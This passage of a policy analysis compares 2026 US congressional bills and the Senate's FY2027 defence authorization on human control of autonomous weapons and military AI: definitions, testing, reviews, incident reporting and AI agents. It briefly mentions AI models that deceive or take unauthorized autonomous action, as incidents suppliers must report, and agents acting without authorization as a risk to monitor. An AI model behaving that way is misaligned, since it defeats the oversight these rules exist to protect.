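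Schiff's bill covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons if they use AI. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without a person, so any one of the three abilities is enough, whereas the directive requires both selecting and engaging. But the bill's duties apply only to weapon systems, and it exempts systems that only identify potential targets, so a program such as Maven could fall outside it.

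Gillibrand's definitions follow the directive, as noted in her office's summary of the bill, *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). Slotkin's bill does not define "autonomous weapon system", but it requires other uses of AI in such weapons to be consistent with the directive of January 2023, so officials would presumably take the definition from there.

### Kelly's definition of ultimate human responsibility

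Kelly's bill is the only one of the six that defines its standard for the human role. It defines "ultimate human responsibility" as "the ability of a human commander or operator to exercise informed human agency" for three purposes. The bill lists these in lettered clauses joined by "and", so a weapon has to satisfy all three.

The opening words require a person to have an ability but not to use it. A weapon can therefore meet the definition through its design and its crew's training, even if an operator who could have stopped a strike never looked at the screen. The services can give this ability to either a commander or an operator. The bill does not define "informed human agency".

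Clause A requires that the person be able "to understand the operational context of the weapon system", through training and suitable design and testing. This context presumably includes the mission, the surroundings and the enemy. An officer could understand all of this without knowing why the weapon selected one vehicle over another. A separate design duty partly addresses this problem by requiring enough information about the weapon's status and "decision logic" for operators to understand and oversee it. The duty applies only as far as practicable, and engineers may struggle to explain that logic accurately if the weapon relies on machine learning.

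Under clause B, the person must be able "to supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force". Because of the "or", a weapon that someone could watch but not stop might satisfy this clause if it were read alone. The bill as a whole calls for both supervision and a means to intervene or terminate, because its design duties list them separately. Clause B also says "thereby guaranteeing human responsibility", but being able to stop a weapon does not settle who must answer for what it does, and the bill assigns no named person to answer for a strike. The clause ends with the qualifier "when appropriate given system design", which might excuse a weapon that nobody can reach after launch.

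Clause C may be the most demanding. The person must be able "to ensure compliance" with US and international law, including the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. To ensure that an attack is proportionate, someone needs to know roughly what the weapon will hit and who is nearby. The clause does not specify whether they must know this when they switch the weapon on or when it fires, which is the point on which the United States and the ICRC disagree.

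None of the clauses requires a person to approve a target, so a weapon with a human on the loop could meet the standard. The bill also defines the use of force as kinetic force, which excludes jamming and cyber attacks.

Kelly's bill would also require operators to take regular proficiency tests in identifying targets and assessing threats manually, so that they can continue a mission if the autonomous system fails. Operators would also need a way to report doubts about a weapon's reliability without fear of reprisal. A companion bill, which Kelly introduced with Republican Senator Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects soldiers' skills, according to the Office of Senator Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*.

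### Watching a weapon or approving its targets

None of the six bills expressly and permanently requires a person to approve every engagement, although some public descriptions give that impression. Senator Slotkin's office announced that under her bill "humans are the ones authorizing when and how" autonomous weapons fire. The bill requires "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", which is the flexible standard in the Pentagon's directive with supervision added. An officer who authorized a launch and then monitored the weapon could satisfy that text even if the software chose every target.

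The House bill's publicity also went further than its text. In *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Congresswoman Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promised "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop". Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* described the aim as ensuring that people make the final decision on lethal force. The text requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". It omits the word "meaningful", and the "or" would let the Pentagon choose oversight alone in every case.

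This duty also applies only to decisions to use a system "for an intentionally lethal purpose". Launching a drone to hunt enemy soldiers clearly qualifies, and attacking an empty radar station does not. An attack on a supply truck is harder to classify if the commander wants to destroy the truck but expects the driver to die.

The RAIDA Act would require personnel to "consistently monitor" any AI-enabled autonomous weapon that the Pentagon deploys. That would normally put a human on the loop. The bill's stated policy is "continuous and rigorous human oversight", but the monitoring requirement uses the looser word "consistently", which might allow gaps.

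Schiff's bill relies more on limits that people set beforehand. A weapon may attack only a designated set of targets within a designated time and area, and may not widen those limits without explicit human authorization. If it cannot complete an attack within them, it must stop until an operator and a commander have reassessed the situation. An armed unmanned vehicle that loses its radio link may attack only targets that an operator has already selected.

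Kelly's bill addresses jamming with a fail-safe that lets a person take manual control, but manual control of a remotely operated drone normally depends on the link that the enemy is jamming. Schiff's rule is easier to carry out, but it takes away the weapon's autonomy in one of the situations where commanders most want it.

Schiff's bill also puts a single "designated commander" in charge of each weapon. The commander is the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon, and must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". Read literally, this could give the duty to someone with no time to judge individual strikes, because the chain of command above a drone crew leads to a general or an admiral. But the bill lets the commander be accountable for a "class of engagements", so in practice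 such an officer would probably set the rules in advance.

One passage of the HALO Act seems to be a drafting mistake. It requires weapons to be designed so that a commander must review actions "contravening applicable law" before the weapon takes them, which suggests that a review could make such actions acceptable. Another section forbids any use of AI that violates the law of armed conflict, so Schiff presumably intended the review to prevent such actions.

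### A second source for five years

The House bill contains the strictest duty on individual targets. For five years after enactment, a commander or operator must use "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence" to verify any target of an autonomous or AI-enabled system. If Maven flagged a building as a missile store, for example, the operator would need other evidence, such as an informant's report or drone video that an analyst had watched.

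Axios described this as a duty to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source. The bill is looser, because AI can partly produce the second source, as when software sharpens and labels a satellite image before an analyst reviews it. The bill is also broader, because it covers every target of such a system, not only those that AI proposed.

The duty is hardest to reconcile with fully autonomous weapons. If a drone finds a tank on its own after launch, nobody can verify that target unless the drone pauses and reports back. On a strict reading, many offensive autonomous weapons would have to operate as semi-autonomous ones until the five years were over. The bill does not define "target", so Pentagon lawyers might avoid this result by applying the word to a group, such as all the tanks in a certain valley, which an officer could verify beforehand.

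The five years run from enactment, regardless of how the technology performs, so the check would never apply to a weapon that entered service in the sixth year. The second source also need not be recent. Just Security cites reports that US commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Nobody has publicly attributed that strike to an AI error, but it illustrates a weakness of the rule. An old file produced without AI could confirm a target that had since become a school.

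### Passing doubtful results up the chain

Gillibrand's bill requires an accountable decision-maker, or a chain of them, for each high-consequence use of AI. They must have procedures for "elevating uncertainty, anomalous outputs, or significant incidents for further human review". If a program that normally proposes a dozen targets a day suddenly proposed several hundred, the operator could pass the results to someone with more time or authority instead of having to approve or reject them alone.

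Just Security counts this escalation requirement among the stronger provisions on human judgment, but it would still depend on somebody noticing a problem. If software confidently labelled a bus as a troop carrier, the result might look ordinary and nobody would escalate it. The bill does not define "anomalous" or require a strike to wait until the review ends. Escalation therefore suits software that advises people better than it suits a weapon that attacks seconds after it detects something, because the review could only happen after the attack.

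For faster systems, the more important part of the same section is the requirement that the accountable people have both the "authority and practical ability" to pause, override, deactivate or terminate the system. A commander with the legal power to stop a weapon but no working connection to it would not meet that requirement.

### Who has to approve a weapon

Schiff's bill would keep the Pentagon directive's two-stage review almost unchanged, with the same senior officials. Coons and Reed's RAIDA Act would also put the review into law, but would start it earlier, before prototyping, and extend it to AI capabilities. It would no longer require several senior officials to agree. The under secretary for research and engineering would carry out the first review alone and the second in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The under secretary for policy, who takes part in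 both reviews under the directive, would have no role.

Each approval under the RAIDA Act lasts three years. The bill also requires the Pentagon to sort weapons by the "appropriate level of human judgment", which Just Security counts as another of the stronger provisions. However, the bill defines the two levels only by risk. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life or safety if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses moderate to high risk. Neither definition specifies what a person must do, and the bill does not require a stricter review or closer supervision for a Level 2 weapon. Level 2 triggers an added requirement only for other AI capabilities, which must undergo a privacy assessment.

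Under Kelly's bill, no service could field an autonomous weapon that can operate without human supervision unless the director of the operational test office (DOT&E) certified that it had passed its tests and still allowed for ultimate human responsibility. The office judges whether weapons work under realistic conditions. An independent tester has less reason than a weapon's developer to approve it, but the office would need enough staff. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

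Gillibrand's bill would require an official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman to approve each high-consequence use in writing. For most offensive autonomous weapons, both chambers of Congress would also have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its missions, and the authorization would expire after three years. Senators could not filibuster the resolution, but the President would have to sign it or Congress would have to override a veto.

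Her bill's rules on development are confusing. For the mainly defensive weapons it permits, the bill allows development only after the Secretary certifies that the weapon has completed operational testing, which can't happen until the weapon has been built. Officials would presumably apply the condition when a weapon was ready for fielding.

Schiff's bill and the RAIDA Act also cover weapons already in service. The RAIDA Act would require weapons that went through the directive's review to go through the Act's new review as well. Schiff's bill would give the Secretary of Defense about a year after enactment to review every covered weapon in use and "immediately cease all use" of any that the Secretary could not certify as compliant. But the repair plan for such a weapon must include any justification "for continued use", so it is unclear whether the ban is absolute.

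The House bill and Slotkin's bill create no new approval requirement. They regulate how the armed forces use a weapon and, apart from the waiver in Slotkin's bill, leave the decision to field it to existing policy.

### What the tests would have to show

Schiff's bill would require tests "with realistic civilian presence, activities, actions, and reactions". A drone on an empty range only has to tell a tank from the ground around it, but in a town people drive pickup trucks that resemble military vehicles and gather round damaged buildings. Their reactions to an attack matter too, because civilians may run from the first explosion, and software that has learned that fighters run may treat them as fighters.

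Schiff's bill is the only one of the six that requires testers to include civilians in their tests. But it does not set a pass mark, such as a maximum rate at which the weapon may mistake civilians for fighters. The weapon has to function as anticipated and be robust enough "to minimize failures". The officials who approve it would have to decide how many mistakes were acceptable, much as they do under the directive.

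Slotkin's bill uses human performance as a benchmark, but only if the Secretary of Defense waives the ban on lethal force without appropriate judgment and supervision. In that case, the chance that the weapon produces a result "inconsistent with commander intent" may not exceed the documented error rate of trained operators who perform equivalent functions under equivalent conditions. Just Security describes this as a testing requirement that goes further than the broad ones in other bills, but weapons that comply with the ban do not have to meet it.

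Just Security describes an early test of Maven that shows why the conditions matter. The system correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Maven recommends targets and is not a weapon, but it would have failed this kind of comparison. Testers would also need to know how well the analysts did in snow, and many military tasks may have no documented human error rate.

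Proving a low error rate takes many trials. If trained operators made one mistake in 100 engagements, testers would need about 300 trials without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the weapon did no worse. A weapon that passed could still cause more harm overall, because at the same error rate as a person it would make ten times as many mistakes if it attacked ten times as many targets. The benchmark also measures results against the commander's intent, not the law, so an unlawful strike that went as the commander intended would not count as an error.

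Kelly's bill focuses on enemy interference. Independent testers would have to simulate an adversary by jamming the weapon's communications, feeding it false signals and trying to manipulate its software. Engineers would have to retest the weapon after any significant software update or change in its operational environment. The director of the test office would also have to publish test standards within 18 months, unclassified as far as practicable, so outside experts could judge whether they were strict enough. The RAIDA Act has the longest list of test duties and requires them however the Pentagon acquires the weapon, so officials could not avoid them by choosing a faster purchasing route.

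### What investigators would have to work with

The Kelly and Schiff bills would require records of the data behind target selection, the weapon's decision logic and the operators' actions. Schiff's bill would also require the records to identify the accountable commander. Investigators could use these records to find out whether an operator had overruled a warning or never received one. The RAIDA Act requires system data to be collected after initial testing but does not require a record of each engagement.

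Kelly's incident repository would also cover near misses, including cases in which a weapon selected the wrong target but nobody fired. He models it on aviation safety reporting, in which pilots and controllers report mistakes before they cause a crash. Schiff's bill also calls for a repository, and the twice-yearly reports to Congress under his bill must account for critical incidents, including those that killed or injured civilians.

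Gillibrand's bill would also require the companies that supply the most capable models to report safety and security problems. They would have 72 hours to report incidents such as the theft of a model or tampering with its training data, and seven days to report model behaviour such as deception or unauthorized autonomous action.

The House bill requires procedures to identify the people who authorize, supervise and terminate each use of force. A year after enactment, the Pentagon would have to report to Congress how far the new rules had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. The bill does not require the Pentagon to report how many mistaken strikes the rules had prevented.

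### The prohibitions

Only Gillibrand's bill starts from a ban on autonomous weapons, and the ban also covers developing and buying them. Slotkin's bill and the RAIDA Act prohibit lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, and Slotkin's bill also requires supervision. Both bills would turn the Pentagon's standard into a legal prohibition. Neither defines "appropriate", and it would be hard to prove that an officer had broken the rule except in an extreme case. The House bill and Kelly's bill contain no outright ban.

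Four bills restrict different uses of AI in nuclear war. Slotkin's bill forbids using AI to execute a launch or detonation, but a program that only advised the President to launch would probably not violate it. Coons and Reed's bill forbids using AI for the decision to launch. Schiff's bill forbids removing a person from actions critical to informing or carrying out the President's decisions, which could also cover the advice that reaches the President. Gillibrand's bill forbids using AI to choose nuclear targets or to launch.

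### Does any bill define meaningful human control?

In a July 2026 Just Security article on civilian protection, Wilbanks and Chappell judged that no Senate bill comprehensively defined "meaningful human control", though Kelly's came closest. The bills' texts support this judgment, and none of the six uses the phrase. The House bill, which the article did not discuss, makes every covered use of force subject to "human command responsibility" but does not define that term either.

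Kelly's definition includes the ability to understand a weapon's use of force and the ability to stop it, which are two parts of what most advocates mean by meaningful human control. Unlike Kelly's, the Schiff and Gillibrand bills expressly require people to limit the weapon beforehand by time, place, and targets or operations. They also require clear ways to shut a weapon down and interfaces that trained operators can understand. These two bills cover more of meaningful human control than Kelly's does, but neither combines these requirements in one definition. A drafter could write a fairly full definition by combining the three bills.

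Even the combined definition would not specify how much time a person needs to judge a target, or how many targets one person can handle. Wilbanks and Chappell ask whether operators who must validate hundreds of recommendations under time pressure can exercise independent judgment. Only Schiff's bill addresses this problem directly, by providing that tests "may include" a check that operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject the system's recommendations. Wilbanks and Chappell list such checks among the bill's requirements, but the word "may" makes them optional.

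## What does the Senate's defence bill for 2027 require, and what does it promote?

The Senate Armed Services Committee combined parts of these bills in its defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which it sent to the full Senate on 15 June. The bill would put rules on human control of autonomous weapons into law. It would also let the President create a military command for robotic systems, order the Pentagon to make AI agents available across the department, and declare a policy of using autonomy as widely as practicable. House and Senate negotiators later wrote a single text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December.

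Section 1647 sets out most of the Senate bill's rules on weapons. It would add them to title 10 of the United States Code, which contains the permanent laws on the armed forces.

### The "maximize uses" passage

Section 1647 opens with a statement of policy that the Pentagon is "to maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable" while providing "appropriate human oversight". The oversight is meant to keep operations within the law of war, treaties, safety rules, the forces' rules of engagement, and protections for Americans' privacy and civil liberties.

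This passage sets a direction but does not oblige the Pentagon to buy or field anything. It contains no quantity, deadline or budget, and officials would judge how much is practicable. The binding part starts in the next subsection, with the words "the Secretary of Defense shall". All five duties there concern control: human judgment, accuracy, understanding of the technology, testing, and the ability to intervene. By contrast, the defence acts for fiscal years 2001 and 2007 set numerical goals for unmanned vehicles and required a preference for them in new programmes.

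The passage could still matter in arguments inside the department. Officials could cite one half of the sentence to support replacing a crewed vehicle with an autonomous one, and the other half to support delaying the replacement.

### Which systems the rules cover

Section 1647 applies to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI used in lethal targeting. The bill lists four steps of targeting: confirming that a target is valid, deciding to engage it, locating and tracking it, and working out how to strike it. All four come after a target has been proposed. If the targeting software Maven first picked out a building as a possible missile store, that use might fall outside the list. If an officer then used Maven to confirm the target, the rules would apply. A separate exemption for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" adds to the uncertainty, because targeting software is not itself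 a weapon.

The bill has ten exemptions, including mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles and non-lethal cyber tools. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that stop very fast or massed attacks by striking equipment such as missiles and drones. The directive limits a similar exemption to the defence of crewed platforms and bases with people in them, but the bill does not. Exempt weapons would not be subject to the bill's requirements for human control, senior review and testing, though the directive would still apply to them.

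One provision in the bill's definitions could matter more than any exemption. Under it, a weapon does not count as autonomous solely because it uses "autonomous terminal guidance to acquire and track a target class" that an operator designated before or at launch. Terminal guidance steers a weapon in the last part of its flight. If a commander launches a drone to find and hit any tank of a certain model, the directive would not treat the drone as semi-autonomous, because a whole class of targets is too broad a choice, but the bill might place it outside the rules altogether.

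Government lawyers could argue against that reading, since a drone that searches a valley for an hour does much more than steer itself in the final seconds. One of the ten exemptions also supports a narrow reading. It covers homing weapons only if an operator designated the individual target and the weapon does not have to tell it apart from others. The drafters would have had little need for that exemption if they had meant to exclude every weapon that homes on a class of targets. But the bill does not define "terminal guidance", and the Pentagon would be the first to interpret it.

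### Judgment, supervision and the ability to stop a weapon

The bill would require the Secretary of Defense to ensure that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and "consistently monitor" any AI-enabled autonomous weapon in use. It leaves "appropriate" undefined. The bill adds a second standard, ultimate human responsibility, and its definition closely follows Senator Kelly's. The first standard requires people to exercise judgment and monitor the weapon, while the second requires only that they be able to act. Neither standard requires a person to approve each target.

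A list of design duties gives more detail:

- **Supervision:** operators can supervise the weapon during its mission.
- **Intervention:** commanders or operators can intervene or end the use of force "at all stages during mission execution".
- **Fail-safes:** a person can take manual control if the weapon is malfunctioning or an enemy is jamming it, feeding it false signals or otherwise attacking it.
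- **Information:** operators receive enough information about the weapon's status and "decision logic" to understand and control it.
- **Records:** the weapon keeps data on target selection, its decision logic and the operators' actions, so that investigators can review an attack afterwards.
- **Legality:** the weapon operates in line with US and international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

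The duties on supervision, intervention and fail-safes apply only "when appropriate given system design", and the entire list applies only "to the maximum extent practicable". Read literally, the second qualifier would require even legality only as far as practicable, which the drafters can hardly have intended. The law of armed conflict binds the armed forces regardless of the bill.

The same section also requires, without such qualifiers, that operators retain a means to disengage or deactivate any deployed system that shows "unintended or illegal behavior". If a drone flies beyond radio contact, the design duties might excuse the missing link, but this duty seems to forbid deploying the drone without another way to stop it. The bill does not specify which provision prevails.

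The bill also adopts the training rules in Kelly's bill, including regular tests of manual skills and a protected way for operators to report doubts about a weapon.

### Testing

The bill makes the director of the operational test office responsible for ensuring that each covered system works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. This applies no matter how the Pentagon buys the system, and whether or not the office already oversees the programme.

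The bill then lists twelve requirements. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is behaviour that nobody designed, such as drones in a swarm reacting to one another so that they all go after the same vehicle. They must test the software against cyber attacks and confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly with new data. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and give them a clear way to switch functions on and off. Testers must also check that changes made after the first operational tests have not weakened critical safety features. None of the requirements sets a maximum error rate.

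The committee kept the two risk levels from Coons and Reed's bill and made the extent of testing depend on them. The more dangerous Level 2 weapons must meet all twelve requirements, while Level 1 weapons must meet only those relevant to their functions and surroundings. Since the section covers only lethal autonomous weapons, few should qualify for Level 1. A programme office would still have a reason to argue for Level 1, because its weapon could then have fewer requirements to meet.

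Kelly's bill would have required a certificate from the test office before a service fielded a weapon that can operate unsupervised, but the committee left this requirement out. Under the committee's bill, the director must "ensure" that weapons work but has no express power to block one.

### Senior review

Every covered weapon would need a review before prototyping or formal development begins and another before fielding. As in Coons and Reed's bill, the under secretary for research and engineering would decide in place of the directive's three officials, but would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs both times. The Secretary of Defense could designate someone else to decide, and the bill sets no minimum rank for that person.

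The reviewers would check much the same things as under the directive, but one condition of the first review goes further. The design must "accommodate varying levels of human oversight without requiring redesign". A drone, for example, would have to work both when an operator approves each strike and when an operator only watches. A commander could then tighten control in a town full of civilians, and a later commander could loosen it without waiting for engineers to redesign the drone.

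Each approval lasts three years and covers any "substantially similar variant". The bill does not specify how similar a variant must be, which leaves much the same gap for retrained software as the directive does.

The bill requires a new review of weapons already in service that the directive's process "exempted", but it does not clearly mention weapons that the process approved. This looks like a drafting error, since the approved weapons include the offensive ones that most need another review. The bill sets no deadline for these reviews.

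### The crisis clause

Unlike the directive, section 1647 has no waiver for urgent military need. It ends instead with a rule of construction under which nothing in the section prevents the lawful use of military capabilities, or prevents the rapid development and deployment of AI-based ones "in a national security crisis, military conflict, or war".

Officials could read this clause as an instruction to complete the reviews quickly in an emergency, or as permission to skip them. On the second reading, the clause would be looser than a waiver, because no official would have to sign anything, notify Congress or declare that a crisis existed. The United States was at war with Iran in 2026, the year the committee wrote the clause, so the condition might have been met that same year.

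Under the clause, the section is "intended to be temporary" until the technology matures enough to need less direct oversight. It has no expiry date or test of maturity, so the rules would remain in force until Congress repealed them. The Secretary would have to report to Congress each year until 2037 on how the Pentagon was carrying them out.

### Incident reports and prohibited uses

The Pentagon would have to keep a central repository of incidents involving autonomous weapons and AI. It would include near misses, as would the one in Kelly's bill. If a drone marked an ambulance as a military truck and the operator stopped it in time, the operator's unit would still report the mistake, and engineers could look for the same fault in other drones. The Pentagon would have to share lessons internally but would not have to publish them.

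The section also prohibits three uses of autonomy and AI, except where another statute allows them. The Secretary may not use either for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This prohibition would go further than existing law, which contains only a statement of policy on this point, but it is narrow. AI could still analyse warnings of an attack or recommend a response, and Liang notes that the committee did not adopt Senator Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

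The ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" restates the directive's standard as a prohibition. The ban on domestic monitoring adds little to existing limits, because it covers only monitoring that the Constitution does not otherwise permit and exempts activities that comply with the law. It may add nothing, because another clause excludes all systems other than lethal autonomous weapons and targeting AI from "the requirements of this section", and domestic monitoring software would normally be neither.

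### Human responsibility and doctrine for autonomous units

Section 1653 covers every weapon, from an unguided bomb to an autonomous drone. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue regulations to keep the use of force under a "clear, accountable, and identifiable human chain of command and control". Decisions to start or end the use of force must be attributable to human commanders and operators, and reviews after an attack must be able to identify who made them.

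For weapons with autonomous or AI functions, the regulations must require exercises that assess automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and whether people can question, override or disengage the system. Most of section 1647 concerns what a weapon allows its operators to do, but these exercises would produce evidence of how operators behave when they have little time and a screen shows them a confident recommendation.

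The section requires weapons to comply with Directive 3000.09 or whatever replaces it, but it misdescribes the directive as requiring that "all individuals in the human chain of command may exercise control" over the weapon. The directive only requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment. If officials took the bill's wording literally, everyone from the weapon's operator to the most senior commander would need a way to control it, and they might give it contradictory orders.

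The same section also prepares for wider use. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to write a doctrine for autonomous warfare, with principles for units that mix people and machines and for "fully autonomous units". The bill describes both kinds of unit as combining "human and machine platforms", so even the second kind would still include a human element. The bill sets no deadline for the doctrine, but the word "shall" makes it mandatory, and therefore a firmer commitment to autonomous warfare than the "maximize uses" passage.

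### Skills and Chinese AI

Section 1649 would require the Pentagon to study whether personnel lose essential skills as they come to rely on AI. A person who has to take over from a jammed weapon would need those skills. Researchers would measure people's performance before they start using an AI system, while they use it routinely and after they lose access to it, and then how long they take to regain their earlier proficiency.

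The study must begin by August 2027. A first report is due a year after enactment, which would leave only a few months for research if the bill became law at the end of 2026. A report on the long-term studies would follow two years later. The section calls for recommendations on training but gives no one the power to delay a weapon because its operators have lost their skills.

Section 1651, whose title refers to a "prohibition on use of certain artificial intelligence", concerns suppliers, not the use of force. It would extend existing restrictions on Chinese AI to ten more named companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, and to models that other developers derive from theirs. An American drone maker that adapted a Chinese model for its software could therefore fall under the restrictions, whatever role people had in controlling the drone.

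### Where the text came from

In section 1647, the committee combined Coons and Reed's bill with Kelly's. The provisions on consistent monitoring, risk levels, the two reviews, three-year approvals, the list of tests and the three prohibitions resemble Coons and Reed's bill. Those on the definition of ultimate human responsibility, fail-safes, records of each engagement, tests of manual skills and the incident repository resemble Kelly's. Liang reported that the study of skills in section 1649 comes from Kelly's companion bill with Senator Cotton. The origin of section 1653 is less clear.

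*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against the bill even though it contained his provision, objecting to the $1.15 trillion cost and to a lack of transparency from the administration. The bill changes who reviews weapons and which ones are exempt, and it would allow a weapon to choose and attack a target while a person watched. The article therefore overstates the provision when it describes it as writing the directive into law and blocking the removal of people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

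The Republican majority accepted the text into the committee's base bill, but there appears to be no public explanation of why. Some of the wording would have made it easier to accept, since the text bans no type of weapon, endorses wider use in its first sentence, allows for crises and describes its rules as temporary. A summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee also presents the section as putting an existing Pentagon review into statute, which makes it sound less like a new burden. The summary lists the section among measures on cyber security, data and AI, while the proposed robotics command appears among the bill's major highlights.

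### A command for robotic and autonomous systems

Section 917 provides that the President "may" establish a United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command (RASCOM) as a unified combatant command, which brings forces from several services under one commander. Liang reported that the committee wanted to mandate the command, but the text only permits it. Neighbouring sections provide that the President "shall" establish six regional commands, so the drafters presumably chose "may" deliberately. The President can already create combatant commands, so the section would mainly set the powers and duties of this one.

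If the President created it, RASCOM would train forces, write doctrine and make sure the services' systems worked together. It would cover drones, unmanned boats and ground vehicles, swarms, the AI that runs them, and defences against enemy drones, but not space systems, autonomous cyber tools or the communications that control nuclear weapons. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force would each have to set up a component with its own career paths and promotion tracks, so that an officer could specialise in robotic systems without falling behind colleagues who fly aircraft or command ships.

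RASCOM would normally support other commands rather than fight its own campaigns. Its commander could control operations in another command's area only if that command transferred control or the Secretary of Defense ordered it.

The Secretary could let the commander sign contracts of up to $20 million each for experiments, prototypes and first fielding. That limit would not apply to equipment a service had already listed in a catalogue at agreed prices. RASCOM would have its own category in the defence budget, which would make its spending easier for Congress to see and harder for the services to divert.

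The commander would become the main authority for operational testing of robotic and autonomous systems, with power to judge whether they are effective and suitable. The Pentagon's independent test office would still oversee programmes on its list. But section 1647 makes that office responsible for autonomous weapons whether or not they are on the list, so the two sections would need reconciling.

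Section 921 would start a smaller reorganisation whether or not the President created the command. Within 180 days, the Navy and the Air Force would each have to send Congress a plan to put most responsibilities for their smaller drones under one accountable official. That official would be accountable for organising, training and equipping forces, not for strikes. The Navy's plan would also cover its unmanned boats and other vehicles. Both plans would leave out the largest drones, such as the Reaper. A joint working group would look for efficiencies across the services and recommend priorities for investment.

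### AI agents and low-cost weapons

Section 1641 contains a firmer instruction to expand the use of AI. The Pentagon "shall" build a department-wide system for finding, deploying and using AI agents "at scale and speed". The bill defines agents as AI systems that can plan, decide and carry out multi-step tasks with limited human intervention. A logistics agent might detect that a unit was short of spare parts, find a supplier and prepare the order. The Pentagon would have to keep a searchable registry of approved agents, set rules on who may build or change them, and ensure that they can work together across networks and classification levels. A plan for this work is due by 15 January 2028.

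Most of these agents, which are not weapons, would probably do office work. Section 1642 requires binding security standards for agents by December 2027, covering what actions each agent may take, how the Pentagon monitors it and how staff respond if it acts without authorization. The bill does not make the Pentagon wait for those standards before it deploys more agents. An agent that helped confirm a target for a lethal strike would also have to meet the requirements of section 1647.

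Section 212 requires the Pentagon to develop weapons in eight categories, including cruise missiles, hypersonic weapons, air-to-air missiles and several kinds of interceptor. The new weapons must cost much less than current ones, suit mass production and be cheap enough to lose in large numbers. Each programme must plan for limited production by fiscal year 2030.

The section does not mention autonomy, and many of these weapons could be semi-autonomous, with an operator choosing the target before launch. It is relevant to autonomy because of the number of weapons involved. One crew can select targets for a few expensive missiles, but an army that fires hundreds of cheap ones at once needs either many more operators or software that does more of the selecting. The committee also wanted a roadmap for mass-producing munitions for small drones, and encouraged Special Operations Command to keep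 buying drones that destroy themselves in an attack.

### Money for autonomy in fiscal 2027

The largest figures are requests from the administration. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that it asked for $1.5 trillion for defence, of which $1.15 trillion would come through yearly appropriations and $350 billion through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. The Office of Management and Budget's budget calls the $350 billion "mandatory" because it would not go through the yearly appropriations laws.

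The request included more than $70 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons, according to DefenseScoop. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that nearly $55 billion would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced Replicator, an earlier Pentagon effort to field large numbers of cheap drones. The group began in late 2025 with about $225 million, and Trimble, in *Debrief*, put the new request at $54.6 billion, more than 240 times as much. Adding the $70 billion and $55 billion totals would probably count some money twice. Both totals include systems that people fly by remote control, and neither shows how much would go to weapons that select their own targets.

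Most of the group's money depended on reconciliation, which the defence authorization bill does not control. According to the Senate committee's summary, the bill authorizes the President's discretionary request, the part funded through yearly appropriations. The only figure for unmanned systems in the summary's highlights is an increase of more than $1 billion for those used at sea. The Congressional Research Service found that, for a selection of major weapon systems, the Senate committee proposed to authorize the amount requested, while its House counterpart proposed $1.7 billion more.

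Actual spending needs a separate law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its spending bill, shows nearly $69 billion moving from the mandatory request into ordinary appropriations. The Autonomous Warfare Group would not necessarily receive that money, since air and missile defence alone accounts for $9.4 billion of the transfer. The spending bill also includes $1.9 billion for munitions new to the Pentagon's inventory, including low-cost cruise missiles. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists drones among the areas that need steady yearly increases and warns against relying on "one-time infusions of cash alone".

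| Stage | Amount | What it would pay for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | More than $70 billion | Drones and weapons against drones | DefenseScoop |
| Request | $54.6 billion, mostly through reconciliation | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Trimble; Breaking Defense |
| Authorization, Senate committee bill | Increase of more than $1 billion | Unmanned systems at sea | Senate Armed Services Committee |
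| Appropriation, Senate committee bill | $1.9 billion | New munitions, many of them low-cost and not necessarily autonomous | Senate Appropriations Committee |

The spending bill text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) is a draft dated 15 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began. The committee still had to amend it and vote on it.

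## What did the House and the final negotiators do with these provisions?

The House of Representatives' defence bill, H.R. 8800, would order the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 and would list matters for it to consider but, unlike the Senate committee's bill, would leave the rules to the department. Negotiators then combined the two bills in a text published on 8 December 2026. Its section headings show that several provisions promoting unmanned and autonomous systems survived in some form, but it is not confirmed whether the Senate's rules on human control did. As of 9 December, no vote on the text had been reported in either chamber.

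### An order to rewrite the directive

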